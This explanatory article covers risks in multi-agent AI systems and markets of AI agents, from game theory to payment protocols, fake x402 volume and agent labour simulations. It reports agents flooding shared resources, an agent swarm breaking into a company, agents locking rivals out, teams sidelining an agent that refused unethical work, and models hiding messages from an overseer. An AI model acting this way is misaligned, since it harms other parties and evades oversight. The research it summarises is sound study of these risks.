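# Markets and Societies of AI Agents: How They Work and What Risks They Carry

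## What multi-agent AI systems are and why their risks are studied separately

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on its surroundings with little supervision. For example, a householder might tell an agent to find a cheaper electricity contract, and the agent would then compare offers, write to suppliers and sign up with one of them. A chatbot that answers a single question barely qualifies as an agent. The person or organisation an agent acts for, here the householder, is called its principal. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act in the same setting and affect one another's results. The householder's agent becomes part of one as soon as a supplier's agent answers its message.

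The line between an agent and an ordinary AI system is not always clear, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges. An agent can also have more than one principal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user, who may all have a claim on the same agent and may disagree. Engineers also use "multi-agent system" more narrowly. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* uses it to mean several large language models (LLMs, the text-trained networks behind chatbots) that use tools in a loop and work together. That definition covers a research assistant that splits one user's question among helpers, but not a buyer's agent negotiating with a seller's, or two pricing programs that never exchange a message. The wider sense covers all of these, as well as swarms, which are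 large groups of agents, usually copies of one model, that work at the same time and can communicate.

Economists have long studied how people and firms trade, quarrel and collude, but AI agents differ from people and firms in ways that change how these interactions turn out. Agents are cheap to copy because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, a developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over millions of instances. They also act quickly, and some social arrangements work only while participants are few and slow. In the paper's example, an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This is a nuisance when one diner does it, but it would break the booking system if the whole town did.

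Agents are also more alike than people are, since many run on a few shared models. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents as "low variance", meaning that copies of one model tend to take the same action in similar circumstances. If one copy makes a bad decision, many others are therefore likely to make it too. A correlated failure occurs when many agents fail at once because they share a model, data or inputs. The paper also notes that agents come to a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to", and that an operator can duplicate or repurpose an agent at will.

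Some differences between AI agents and people make cooperation easier. A developer can give two agents an identical objective, whereas two footballers on one team rarely want exactly the same thing, because each may also want to score the winning goal. Because agents consist of code, they may also one day be able to prove things about themselves to each other that people cannot.

### Shared interests, equilibrium and waste

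Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, the options open to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of options. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts games by how far the players' payoffs agree. In games of pure common interest, whatever raises one player's payoff raises everyone's. In games of pure conflict, whatever one player gains the other loses, and the game is zero-sum if the gains and losses cancel exactly. All other games are mixed-motive, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly clash.

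Most interactions between agents involve mixed motives. With two players, two options each and payoffs reduced to rankings, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is rare among three players, because two of them can usually gain by siding against the third. AI research has nevertheless focused much of its effort on games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. Dafoe and colleagues found that around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to conflict games, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research.

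That focus had a good technical reason. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, a program that plays its equilibrium strategy is guaranteed a minimum payoff whatever its opponent does, and a computer can find that strategy efficiently. A developer can therefore build a strong poker program without knowing who its opponent will be. Outside zero-sum games, playing an equilibrium strategy no longer provides this guarantee. For example, everybody driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everybody driving on the right, but even a skilled driver who keeps left is dangerous where everyone else keeps right.

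An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. The standard test is whether the outcome lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Hammond and colleagues call any mixed-motive outcome off that frontier "conflict", so the term covers a depleted fishery as well as a war.

### Two loyal agents and two poorer principals

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest game in which choices that are good for each player lead to an outcome off the frontier. Suppose companies A and B rent time on the same computing service, and each has an agent that submits its jobs. An agent can hold back, sending a request only when it has work to do, or it can flood the service with requests to grab each free slot. Flooding wins slots from the other company, but it also wastes capacity, because the service has to process all those requests. The table shows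 the dollar value of the work each company gets done in a day.

| | B's agent holds back | B's agent floods |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent holds back** | A 300, B 300 | A 100, B 400 |
| **A's agent floods** | A 400, B 100 | A 200, B 200 |

Flooding earns A an extra $100 whatever B's agent does. A gets $400 instead of $300 if B's agent holds back, and $200 instead of $100 if B's agent floods. An agent that serves A faithfully will therefore flood. B's agent faces the same payoffs and also floods, so each company ends up with $200 when both could have had $300. This outcome is the only equilibrium, and the only one of the four possible outcomes that is off the Pareto frontier.

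This problem arises even though both agents are fully aligned in Hammond and colleagues' sense, meaning that each acts according to what its own principal wants and values. Making them more loyal would therefore not help. If A alone retrains its agent to hold back, A's result falls from $200 to $100 and B's rises to $400, so neither company has a reason to fix the situation by itself. A change in the agents' surroundings does fix it. Suppose the service charges $150 a day for flooding. Against a restrained rival, an agent now earns $250 by flooding and $300 by holding back. Against a flooding rival, it earns $50 by flooding and $100 by holding back. Both agents therefore hold back, with their loyalties unchanged, and neither company pays the charge.

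The example is only slightly stylised. In one experiment Anthropic describes, agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

In game theory, repeating the game is one way to escape the dilemma without an outside authority. Suppose the companies meet every day, each agent holds back until the other floods and then floods forever, and a dollar tomorrow is worth *d* dollars today. Holding back forever is worth 300/(1 − *d*). Flooding today brings 400 now and 200 on every later day, or 400 + 200*d*/(1 − *d*). Holding back is at least as profitable once *d* reaches one half, so moderately patient agents can cooperate. But each agent must be able to see what the other did and must expect to meet it again, which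 is hard to ensure when operators can replace their agents overnight.

Similarity might also lead agents to cooperate. An agent facing a copy of itself might reason that if it cooperates, the copy will too. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. The evidence so far is discouraging. Anthropic ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy, which led them to defect (make the selfish choice) at the same moment and reduced their total reward.

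### Is alignment of each agent enough?

The dilemma is central to the argument that multi-agent risks need separate study. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem, between one principal and the agent below it. They call the problem between several principals, all of whose preferences count, "horizontal". It involves bargaining, trust and commitment (binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or brings a penalty). Completely solving the vertical problem would not solve the horizontal one. Hammond and colleagues go further, saying that capable, aligned agents can produce arbitrarily disastrous outcomes even when their objectives are arbitrarily similar. They also acknowledge that agents can do less for principals who are bitterly opposed to each other.

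One objection is that this definition of alignment is too narrow. Some writers use the word to mean that a system is good, not just obedient, and a good agent might hold back out of regard for company B. The objection has some force, but a considerate agent earns its principal only $100 when it faces a merely loyal one. Customers therefore have a motive to choose loyal agents, and considerate agents solve the problem only if nearly everyone uses them.

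There is also direct evidence that good conduct in single agents does not necessarily carry over to groups, even when all the agents are on the same side. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams running on the same model, using 12 business tasks with a built-in ethical tension. The teams scored higher on the business goal but lower on ethics, which the study measured mainly against the developer's published rules for the model. In the consulting tasks, single agents running on Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams on a seven-point scale, or 2.27 points higher when outright refusals to do the work were excluded. Refusals did little to hold back a team, because the other agents stopped emailing the one that refused and carried on. The researchers claim only that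 realistic scenarios with such a gap exist, not that every model shows it.

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment at one level does not guarantee good outcomes at the next. Aligned individuals can form a problematic collective, and an aligned collective can still do damage as it interacts with other institutions and incentives change.

### The case for waiting

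The opposing view has two parts. The first is that researchers should make a single agent safe before studying many, because everything else depends on it. Even people who work on multi-agent risk accept much of this argument. Hammond and colleagues agree that the safety of one advanced system is far from solved and that adding agents only makes the problem more complex. In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) describes as valid the arguments that a single dominant AI is the more important source of existential risk.

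Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe an optimistic view in which, once one person can safely delegate to one AI system, human institutions can handle the problems of many people and many systems by ordinary, non-technical means. Two precedents support this view. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the harm, and a loosely organised community of engineers governs the internet's protocols. The "flash crash" of May 2010, a sudden stock-market plunge that Critch and Krueger attribute to the trading algorithms of competing firms, supports a more pessimistic view. They do not predict which precedent AI will follow, and conclude that it is wise to work out the technical problems of many principals and many agents before anyone needs the answers.

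Their better argument against waiting is what they call the multiplicity thesis. If somebody builds a powerful system that serves one principal well, outsiders have a motive to demand a share of control, the creators may fall out over its use, selling copies becomes profitable, and rival groups try to replicate it. The period with one principal and one agent would therefore be short. Fourteen years from discovery to treaty is quick for diplomacy, but it is a very long time in software. In any case, people have deployed multi-agent systems without waiting for the single-agent problem to be solved. In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the Hammond survey, said that most of the dynamics in the survey had yet to emerge. By August 2026, Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* could draw on several real cases, including a swarm of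 OpenAI agents that broke into another company.

The opposing view also holds that stronger models will learn to coordinate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that multi-agent systems will be used almost everywhere and will rely on training for teamwork instead of elaborate prompts. Signs of progress appeared when Anthropic had swarms of agents build a computer game together. Agents on older models proposed hundreds of conflicting code changes that came to nothing. Those on later models avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only agents on the newest model, Sonnet 5, both shared code and got most of their changes accepted.

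The optimists may well be right, then, about agents with the same goal. Hammond and colleagues themselves expect miscoordination, in which agents fail to cooperate despite sharing a goal, to shrink as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Such agents fail because they lack skill or information, and more capable models have more of both.

That reasoning does not apply to conflict and collusion, where the obstacle is an incentive. In the computing-service example, a more capable agent has the same $100 advantage from flooding and finds it sooner. But capability can also help, since a better negotiator may spot a deal that a worse one misses. Anthropic saw both effects when it gave three agents incompatible instructions for the same piece of software. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force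 or never settled. Yet the Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before making peace. The trend is clearer for collusion, though the tests are old. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues, reported by Hammond and colleagues, one model had to pass hidden messages to another while an overseer watched. GPT-2 never succeeded, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time and GPT-4 26%.

The optimistic forecast needs a qualification even for teams with one goal. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked single agents and teams of nine to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. No program could meet both the safety target and the cost target, so the results show which one the builders gave up. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower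 than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so stronger models don't always make worse teams. But a team's behaviour can't be inferred from a single agent's, and better teamwork on the assigned goal may do nothing to meet a safety requirement that no team member is responsible for.

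Making agents more capable may eliminate miscoordination, but it can make conflict and collusion worse. Which of these risks are a concern in a given deployment depends on the agents' goals, and researchers came to classify the risks by those goals.

### From over-optimisation to a catalogue of risks

Manheim made an early attempt at such a classification, based on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking its goal once someone optimises it hard. In his simplest model, several agents raise the same metric. This helps each agent achieve its goal up to a threshold, beyond which further increases do harm. Manheim used the term accidental steering for cases where each agent's contribution is below the threshold but the total exceeds it. For example, if the threshold is 10, four agents that each add 3 will together reach 12. The other four failures he named are coordination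 failures, adversarial misalignment, input spoofing and filtering, and goal co-option, in which one agent takes over another's objective.

Three research programmes broadened the subject in 2020. Critch and Krueger classified delegation by the number of humans and then the number of AI systems, from single/single to multi/multi, and linked this classification to human survival. Dafoe and colleagues founded the field of "cooperative AI" to study the skills and institutions that cooperation needs: understanding others, communicating, making commitments, and building norms and rules. Jesse Clifton's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, focused on preventing conflict between very powerful AI systems and drew on international relations as much as computer science. The literature is still small. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible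 AI Divides* (2026) looked for themes that connect research on AI safety with research on AI ethics. The rarest theme, found in six papers, was that AI systems that are safe individually are not necessarily safe together.

The 2025 survey by Hammond and colleagues brings these strands together in a catalogue of multi-agent risks. It first classifies failures by whether cooperation is desirable. When it is, agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, and agents with different goals can come into conflict. When cooperation is undesirable, as between competing sellers, the failure is collusion. The survey also lists seven risk factors, which are mechanisms that can lead to any of these three failures.

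| | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. |
| Failure mode | Conflict | Agents with different goals end up off the Pareto frontier. |
| Failure mode | Collusion | Agents cooperate where they are meant to compete or act independently. |
| Risk factor | Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that bears on a joint decision and another does not. |
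| Risk factor | Network effects | A small change in a few agents or links alters the behaviour of the whole network. |
| Risk factor | Selection pressures | Training, competition or users' choices favour agents that behave badly. |
| Risk factor | Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops and unpredictable swings. |
| Risk factor | Commitment and trust | Agents cannot bind themselves to a good deal, or can bind themselves to a threat. |
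| Risk factor | Emergent agency (collective agency) | A group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. |
| Risk factor | Multi-agent security | Interacting agents create attack methods and weak points that a lone agent lacks. |

The risk factors overlap and often act in sequence. For example, private information may start a conflict, feedback between the agents may escalate it, and a lack of trust may then block a truce. The list of factors is not meant to be complete.

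They also exclude any risk that would arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, as well as the alignment of individual agents, however important. Their perspective is mainly technical. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a later framework for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), focuses instead on deploying agents across organisational boundaries. Hammond and colleagues state that they almost entirely neglect the benefits of multi-agent systems, including help with human cooperation, greater robustness and a wider spread of AI's gains. This deliberate omission is the largest in the 2025 survey. Readers can therefore use the catalogue to look for hazards, but not to judge whether a particular market or team of agents does more harm than good.

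## How markets of AI agents work

The benefits of AI agents are easiest to see in trade. Finding a seller, comparing terms and haggling take time, so many worthwhile deals never happen. An agent can do this work while taking up little of its principal's time. But it has to find a seller it can trust, prove that it may spend its principal's money, and check that it got what it paid for. Engineers have had to build new systems for each of these steps.

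### One purchase, from search to dispute

Suppose a small publisher tells its agent to spend at most $80 on a Portuguese translation of a manual, and the agent buys it from a translation firm's agent. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the technology for such trades, splits a transaction into six stages: discovery, negotiation, the work, verification, payment and dispute.

The publisher's agent first needs a list of sellers. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), agents publish machine-readable "agent cards" that list their skills, and other agents can then message them and hand them tasks. A2A assumes that the two sides already trust each other. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a draft standard for Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain and no single company controls). It proposes three public registries for agents that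 don't already trust each other. An identity registry gives each agent a number that leads to its card, a reputation registry collects clients' ratings, and a validation registry records independent checks, such as a second agent redoing the job.

Next, the two agents agree on a specification, a deadline and a price, say $60. They can negotiate in ordinary language, which is convenient but lets a seller influence a buyer through wording alone. Sun and colleagues therefore list "persuasion robustness" as a requirement for this stage, meaning that a buyer's agent should make the same offer given the same facts, however the seller phrases them.

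Online payment systems are designed for a person clicking "buy" on a trusted page. A merchant that receives an order from an agent can't tell whether the user authorised it, or whether it reflects what the user wanted. Google Cloud announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is meant to close this gap. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, relies on signed digital documents called mandates. The seller signs a checkout that lists the goods and the price. A checkout mandate proves to the seller that the agent may buy exactly these goods, and a payment mandate proves to the payment companies that it may pay for them. Both mandates contain a cryptographic hash of the checkout, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. If the seller later raised the price, its checkout would no longer match the mandates.

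If the publisher is at the screen, a person approves the final checkout. If not, the publisher signs a set of limits in advance, such as "a Portuguese translation for at most $80", and the agent signs the final mandates with its own key. The seller and the payment companies must then check the purchase against the limits in deterministic code, because the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. For the same reason, a language model may not run the screen where the user gives consent. The agent may reuse a permission only if the first purchase was rejected.

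AP2 covers an agent's authority to pay but does not specify the means of payment. Another protocol, x402, handles the payment itself. When an agent requests a paid web resource, the server replies with the code "402 Payment Required" and its terms. The agent signs a transfer of a stablecoin, a digital token that tracks the dollar. A company called a facilitator then records the transfer on a blockchain and covers the network fee, known as gas. This suits purchases far too small for a credit card. The translation firm's agent might, for instance, pay a tenth of a cent for each dictionary lookup. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes x402 as handling payment and registries like ERC-8004 as handling decisions about whom to trust.

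In a typical arrangement, the publisher's agent locks $60 in escrow at the start, a third agent evaluates the finished translation, and the escrow releases the money if that agent approves. The publisher can still pay for gibberish even when every component works correctly, because an authorised approval may rest on very little evidence. Sun and colleagues examined 12 systems and standards and found none that fully limits the acceptance of bad work. Seven offer some protection under extra assumptions, and five, including AP2 and x402, offer none. In two of the escrow designs, an honest seller with a good translation also has no assured way to get paid if the evaluator refuses to approve it. Adding more evaluators may not help much if they all run on the same model.

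If the publisher complains, AP2's mandates and receipts show what each party saw and approved. These records could prove that the publisher's agent agreed to pay $60 for a translation, but not that the translation was good. The specification leaves the dispute procedure to others.

### How much agents buy

Agents buy very little compared with ordinary shoppers. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday in 2026, according to New York Times figures reported in Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). Stripe processed $40 billion in total payments over the same weekend a year earlier, so the agents' share is around 0.05%. But agent orders are growing fast. Among shops that use its fraud-prevention software, Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 peak season (*Agentic BFCM*, 2026).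 The average agent order was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. Forter has a commercial interest in this growth because it sells services for agent purchases, and the number of orders may still be small because it started so low.

Shoppers and retailers have both been cautious about AI shopping agents. Although 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them, according to Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026). Retailers disagree about how much access to give agents, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that Amazon blocks outside agents altogether.

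x402 is a protocol for payments between machines, and most of its activity is on the Base blockchain. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base in the 280 days to 23 June 2026. They totaled $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. The researchers then examined how many of these payments were real purchases.

Ling and colleagues looked for fake trading among AI agents by tracing whether the money ever left the payer's own circle of wallets. They couldn't rely on the usual signs, which are identical amounts, mechanical timing and a common source of funds, because a genuine agent also pays a fixed price at regular intervals from a wallet that its operator tops up. In 21% of the payments, the money provably stayed inside the circle, because a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 64% passed between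 linked wallets, such as wallets funded by the same unusual source. Some of these payments may be a platform's legitimate internal bookkeeping, but they don't show that anybody outside wanted the service. Only 15% went to a recipient outside any group of wallets that the researchers could identify.

Provably fictitious payments made up 54% of the total value. Genuine demand therefore lies between $187,861, the amount shown to have reached named services, and $20.3 million, the amount not proven fictitious. Inflating the payment count costs almost nothing, because facilitators cover the gas and anyone can send money in circles for free. Even the gas for all 136.7 million payments came to only about $355,583. Ling and colleagues see the inflation as an example of Goodhart's law, because operators stood to gain rewards from a high count. The protocol's catalogue also gives an inflated picture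 of supply. It advertised 25,163 paid resources on Base, but these led to only 811 distinct recipients, of which 249 had ever earned as much as $10.

The registries have the same problem. By May 2026, people had registered more than 170,000 agents under ERC-8004 on three blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one live service. The standard forbids owners to rate their own agents, but they can still do so from new accounts. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as fake accounts acting together. Without their ratings, 87% of the rated agents on Base had no valid feedback. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation ranged from about a quarter of a cent to 5.5 cents. Nobody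 had yet deployed the validation registry, which is supposed to provide stronger checks.

An agent that searched these registries for a translator in 2026 would have learned very little about which ones to trust. Most of what is known about how agents trade therefore comes from theory and from markets that researchers built themselves.

### The sandbox economy

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact. It describes these economies by their origin and permeability. A sandbox economy is intentional if somebody designs it, and emergent if it arises as a by-product of people adopting agents. Its permeability is the extent to which events inside it can affect the human economy and vice versa.

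The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes an intentional and nearly impermeable economy. Its agents bid virtual money for the chance to act on a shared problem and gain or lose money according to what they contribute. Because the money is virtual, no person would lose anything in a crash. Shopping agents that pay real shops are the opposite case, both emergent and permeable. Tomašev and colleagues point out that in a fully emergent and permeable sandbox, agents are just taking part in the ordinary economy. They keep the word "sandbox" because it draws attention to the alternatives.

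"Virtual Agent Economies" predicts that, unless something changes, the agent economy will be emergent (arising without a plan) and permeable (open to exchange with the human economy). Companies are releasing agents for their own reasons, and shared standards such as A2A already let those agents deal with one another. The economy will tend to be permeable because an agent that can't reach real goods, services and money is of little use to its principal. One firm's caution does little to insulate the economy as a whole. Amazon can keep outside agents off its own site, for example, but shoppers can send them elsewhere. Sealing off the agents' markets would require many firms and governments to act together, even though each may gain by staying connected.

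This forecast is the paper's starting assumption, and the 2026 data support only part of it. Agents pay with ordinary cards and dollar-backed tokens, which makes their economy permeable, but it is not yet the "vast" economy that Tomašev and colleagues expect. Retailers that block agents could also split it into separate parts, each belonging to one platform, an outcome that the two dimensions don't describe well.

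The main gain would come from deals that are too small or fiddly for most people to negotiate with a stranger. In one of the paper's examples, two assistants try to book the same holiday flat for their users. One user cares most about the beach and the other about public transport. Once the assistants discover this, one can give up the flat in return for a payment that it later spends on something its user wants more. Agents could also pass payments down a chain to others that contributed to a result, which would reward agents for specialising in what they do well.

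Besides these gains, Tomašev and colleagues warn of two main harms. The first is systemic risk. In a permeable economy, a crisis among agents can spread to people, possibly before anyone has time to intervene. They cite the flash crash of 2010 as a warning. The second is inequality. People whose agents have better models, more data and more computing power will get better terms, and because agents can negotiate so often, small advantages may add up. They also imagine "high-frequency negotiation", in which assistants haggle constantly over everything, and suggest that the extra computation could be seen as going toward reconciling people's preferences. But economists showed in the 1980s that no amount of haggling is guaranteed to find every good deal.

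### Why a good deal can fail

A seller's agent knows the lowest price its principal would accept, and a buyer's agent knows the highest price its principal would pay. Neither knows the other's figure. Suppose each figure is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, and both agents know this. The buyer's agent submits a sealed bid and the seller's agent a sealed asking price. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint between the two. Otherwise, they don't trade. Economists call this a split-the-difference double auction.

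If both agents were honest, they would trade whenever the buyer valued the item more than the seller did. Honesty is expensive, however, because a lower bid pulls down the midpoint. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out in 1983 how far self-interested traders will shade their figures. In the equilibrium in which bids and asking prices rise in a straight line with the true values *v* (the buyer's) and *c* (the seller's), measured in dollars, the strategies are

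- buyer's bid = 2*v*/3 + 8.33
- seller's asking price = 2*c*/3 + 25

The buyer's rule follows from a simple balance. Under the seller's rule, asking prices are spread evenly from $25 to about $92. Suppose the buyer's agent considers raising its bid *b* by one dollar. This captures the sellers who ask just above *b*, and each such deal is worth *v* − *b*. But it also adds 50 cents to the price of every deal the agent would have made anyway, with the sellers who ask between $25 and *b*. The best bid makes the two effects equal:

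*v* − *b* = (*b* − 25)/2, so *b* = (2*v* + 25)/3 = 2*v*/3 + 8.33

The same reasoning gives the seller's rule, which makes the pair an equilibrium.

If a bicycle is worth $80 to the buyer and $60 to the seller, the buyer's agent bids $61.67 and the seller's agent asks $65, so they don't trade and together miss a gain of $20. If the bicycle is worth only $50 to the seller, the asking price drops to $58.33 and they trade at $60. In general, the bid reaches the asking price only when 2(*v* − *c*)/3 is at least 16.67, so the buyer must value the item at least $25 more than the seller does, which is a gap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

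Half of all random pairs could gain from trading, but only 28% do. The lost deals are the less valuable ones, so the pairs still get about 84% of the possible gains. The average gain per pair is $14.06, compared with $16.67 if every worthwhile deal went through.

Smarter agents do not remove this loss, because the calculation already assumes that both reason perfectly. Honest bidding would hurt an agent's own principal. For a buyer with a value of $80, the shaded bid of $61.67 earns $15.13 on average, while an honest bid of $80 earns $11.34. Changing the rules does not eliminate the loss either. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when the buyer's and seller's ranges of values overlap, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without outside money. The theorem applies to a thousand rounds of rapid offers as well as to a single sealed bid. When values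 are evenly spread, no such procedure loses less than the equilibrium above.

An outsider could remove the incentive to lie by charging the buyer the seller's stated value and paying the seller the buyer's stated value. Neither agent could then change its own price by lying, but the outsider's subsidy would equal the whole gain from the trade. Agents could also avoid the bargaining loss if they could prove their principals' true values to each other and the principals agreed to reveal them. Competition is the more common remedy. When many buyers and sellers meet in one market, each has less influence over the price and less reason to misstate its value. Easier search can therefore reduce the bargaining loss as well.

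That remedy works only if agents compare their options. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal et al., 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to test this. Customers' agents looked for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for an order. The best models came close to the greatest possible benefit for customers, but only when the search returned ideal matches, and their results got sharply worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, so a fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. If later models share this tendency, businesses will compete on response time, and much of the benefit of easy search will be lost.

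### When one side has the better agent

The bargaining model treats both agents as equally skilled. In December 2025, Anthropic tested what happens when they aren't, using real belongings. *Project Deal* (2026) recruited 69 employees and gave each a $100 budget. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded for them in a workplace chat channel. The employees could not step in once trading began. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the owners later met to exchange the goods. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Still, participants judged the deals fair on the whole, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

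Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but people exchanged goods based on only one run. In two of the runs, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead of Opus 4.5. People with Opus agents completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, sellers with Opus agents got $2.68 more and buyers with Opus agents paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when the seller had an Opus agent and $38 when the same seller had a Haiku agent, with the same buyer both times.

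The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by the two models scored 4.05 and 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance. People who told their agents to bargain hard also set higher asking prices, and once the researchers accounted for this, the instructions made no significant difference to prices.

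The participants were volunteers from one company who traded with colleagues in a friendly market, and there were only two mixed runs. Still, the random assignment of models makes the price gap credible. A seller that wants to profit from a customer's weak agent would probably try harder than these colleagues did.

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more extreme conclusion from a theoretical model in which a fixed stock of money circulates among agents. Each agent divides its spending between the others' products and its own production. It keeps the money it spends on itself, but money it spends elsewhere returns only if others buy from it. Suppose there are two agents, A and B, and B spends all its money on A's products. If A spends only on its own production, it ends up with all the money and gets a benefit of *a* per dollar. If A instead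 buys everything from B, the two pass the money back and forth, and A holds half of it on average. A then gets an average benefit of *b*/2 per dollar of the total stock, where *b* is its benefit per dollar spent on B's products. Buying from B is worthwhile for A only if *b* is at least twice *a*.

With more than two agents, Cai and colleagues find equilibria in which much weaker agents buy nothing from much stronger ones and so don't benefit from them. The weak agents have too little to sell to earn back what they would spend. The result depends on a closed economy with unchanging spending patterns and free recycling of one's own money, so it is a poor forecast of actual shopping. But it shows that a buyer with nothing to offer in return gains nothing from a highly capable seller, a limit on the gains from trade that comparing prices doesn't reveal.

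### Agents that work for each other

Researchers have started to simulate labour markets in which agents hire other agents. The buyer's main difficulty in these markets is that it can't see how skilled a worker is. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) introduces one such simulation, called AI-Work. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or forgoes income to train a skill. Skills are hidden, but past performance feeds into a public reputation, and the platform awards jobs using a formula that weights reputation at 0.6 and price at 0.4. Eight language models and two simple fixed strategies competed for 100 rounds, with 16 jobs in each.

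The open model GPT-OSS-120B came first, with 15.0% of the market. It won 93% of its bids by charging an average of 55% of the posted budget. GPT-5 took 14.2% at noticeably higher prices. Llama 4 Maverick never trained and got 3.7%, less than either fixed strategy. The ranking is out of date because the models are from 2025, but the findings about the market's rules may hold for longer. Agents undercut one another and trained less when the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, and they trained more when it tied pay to the quality of their work.

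AI-Work also points to a kind of inequality that is limited in human labour markets, where one person can do only so many jobs. An agent can take many more by running copies of itself. In simulations with 100 agents that followed random strategies, Chiu and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents get equal shares and near 1 when one takes everything. It was 0.70 when all the jobs needed the same skill and 0.24 when there were 64 kinds of skill. More than one agent can do well when jobs need different skills and agents have a separate reputation for each.

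In AI-Work the platform assigns each job and performance is scored automatically. In *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026), the agents make those judgments themselves. The market has 25 agents, running on five models and divided among five specialisms, and a pool of 234 real tasks such as editing documents and querying data. Every agent both posts tasks and bids for tasks posted by others. The winning bidder is guaranteed half its price, and the poster decides whether to pay the rest after seeing the work. On a $10 contract the poster can keep up to $5, and only the record of its past payments gives it a reason not to. The trade created value, but disputes over payment persisted. The agents also drifted into roles, some mostly posting work and others mostly doing it, and formed pairs that hired each other. These habits developed under strong pressure to make money, because every six rounds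 the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest.

In both studies, the agents were told that they were in a market. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested whether agents would trade without being given buyers, sellers or a strategy. They placed six identical agents in each of 24 small worlds for 25 simulated days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day plus a small amount each time it used its model, and dropped out at zero. It could earn energy only by solving one of three cybersecurity puzzles a day. Agents could talk, vote and send each other energy, but their instructions didn't include a reason to do so.

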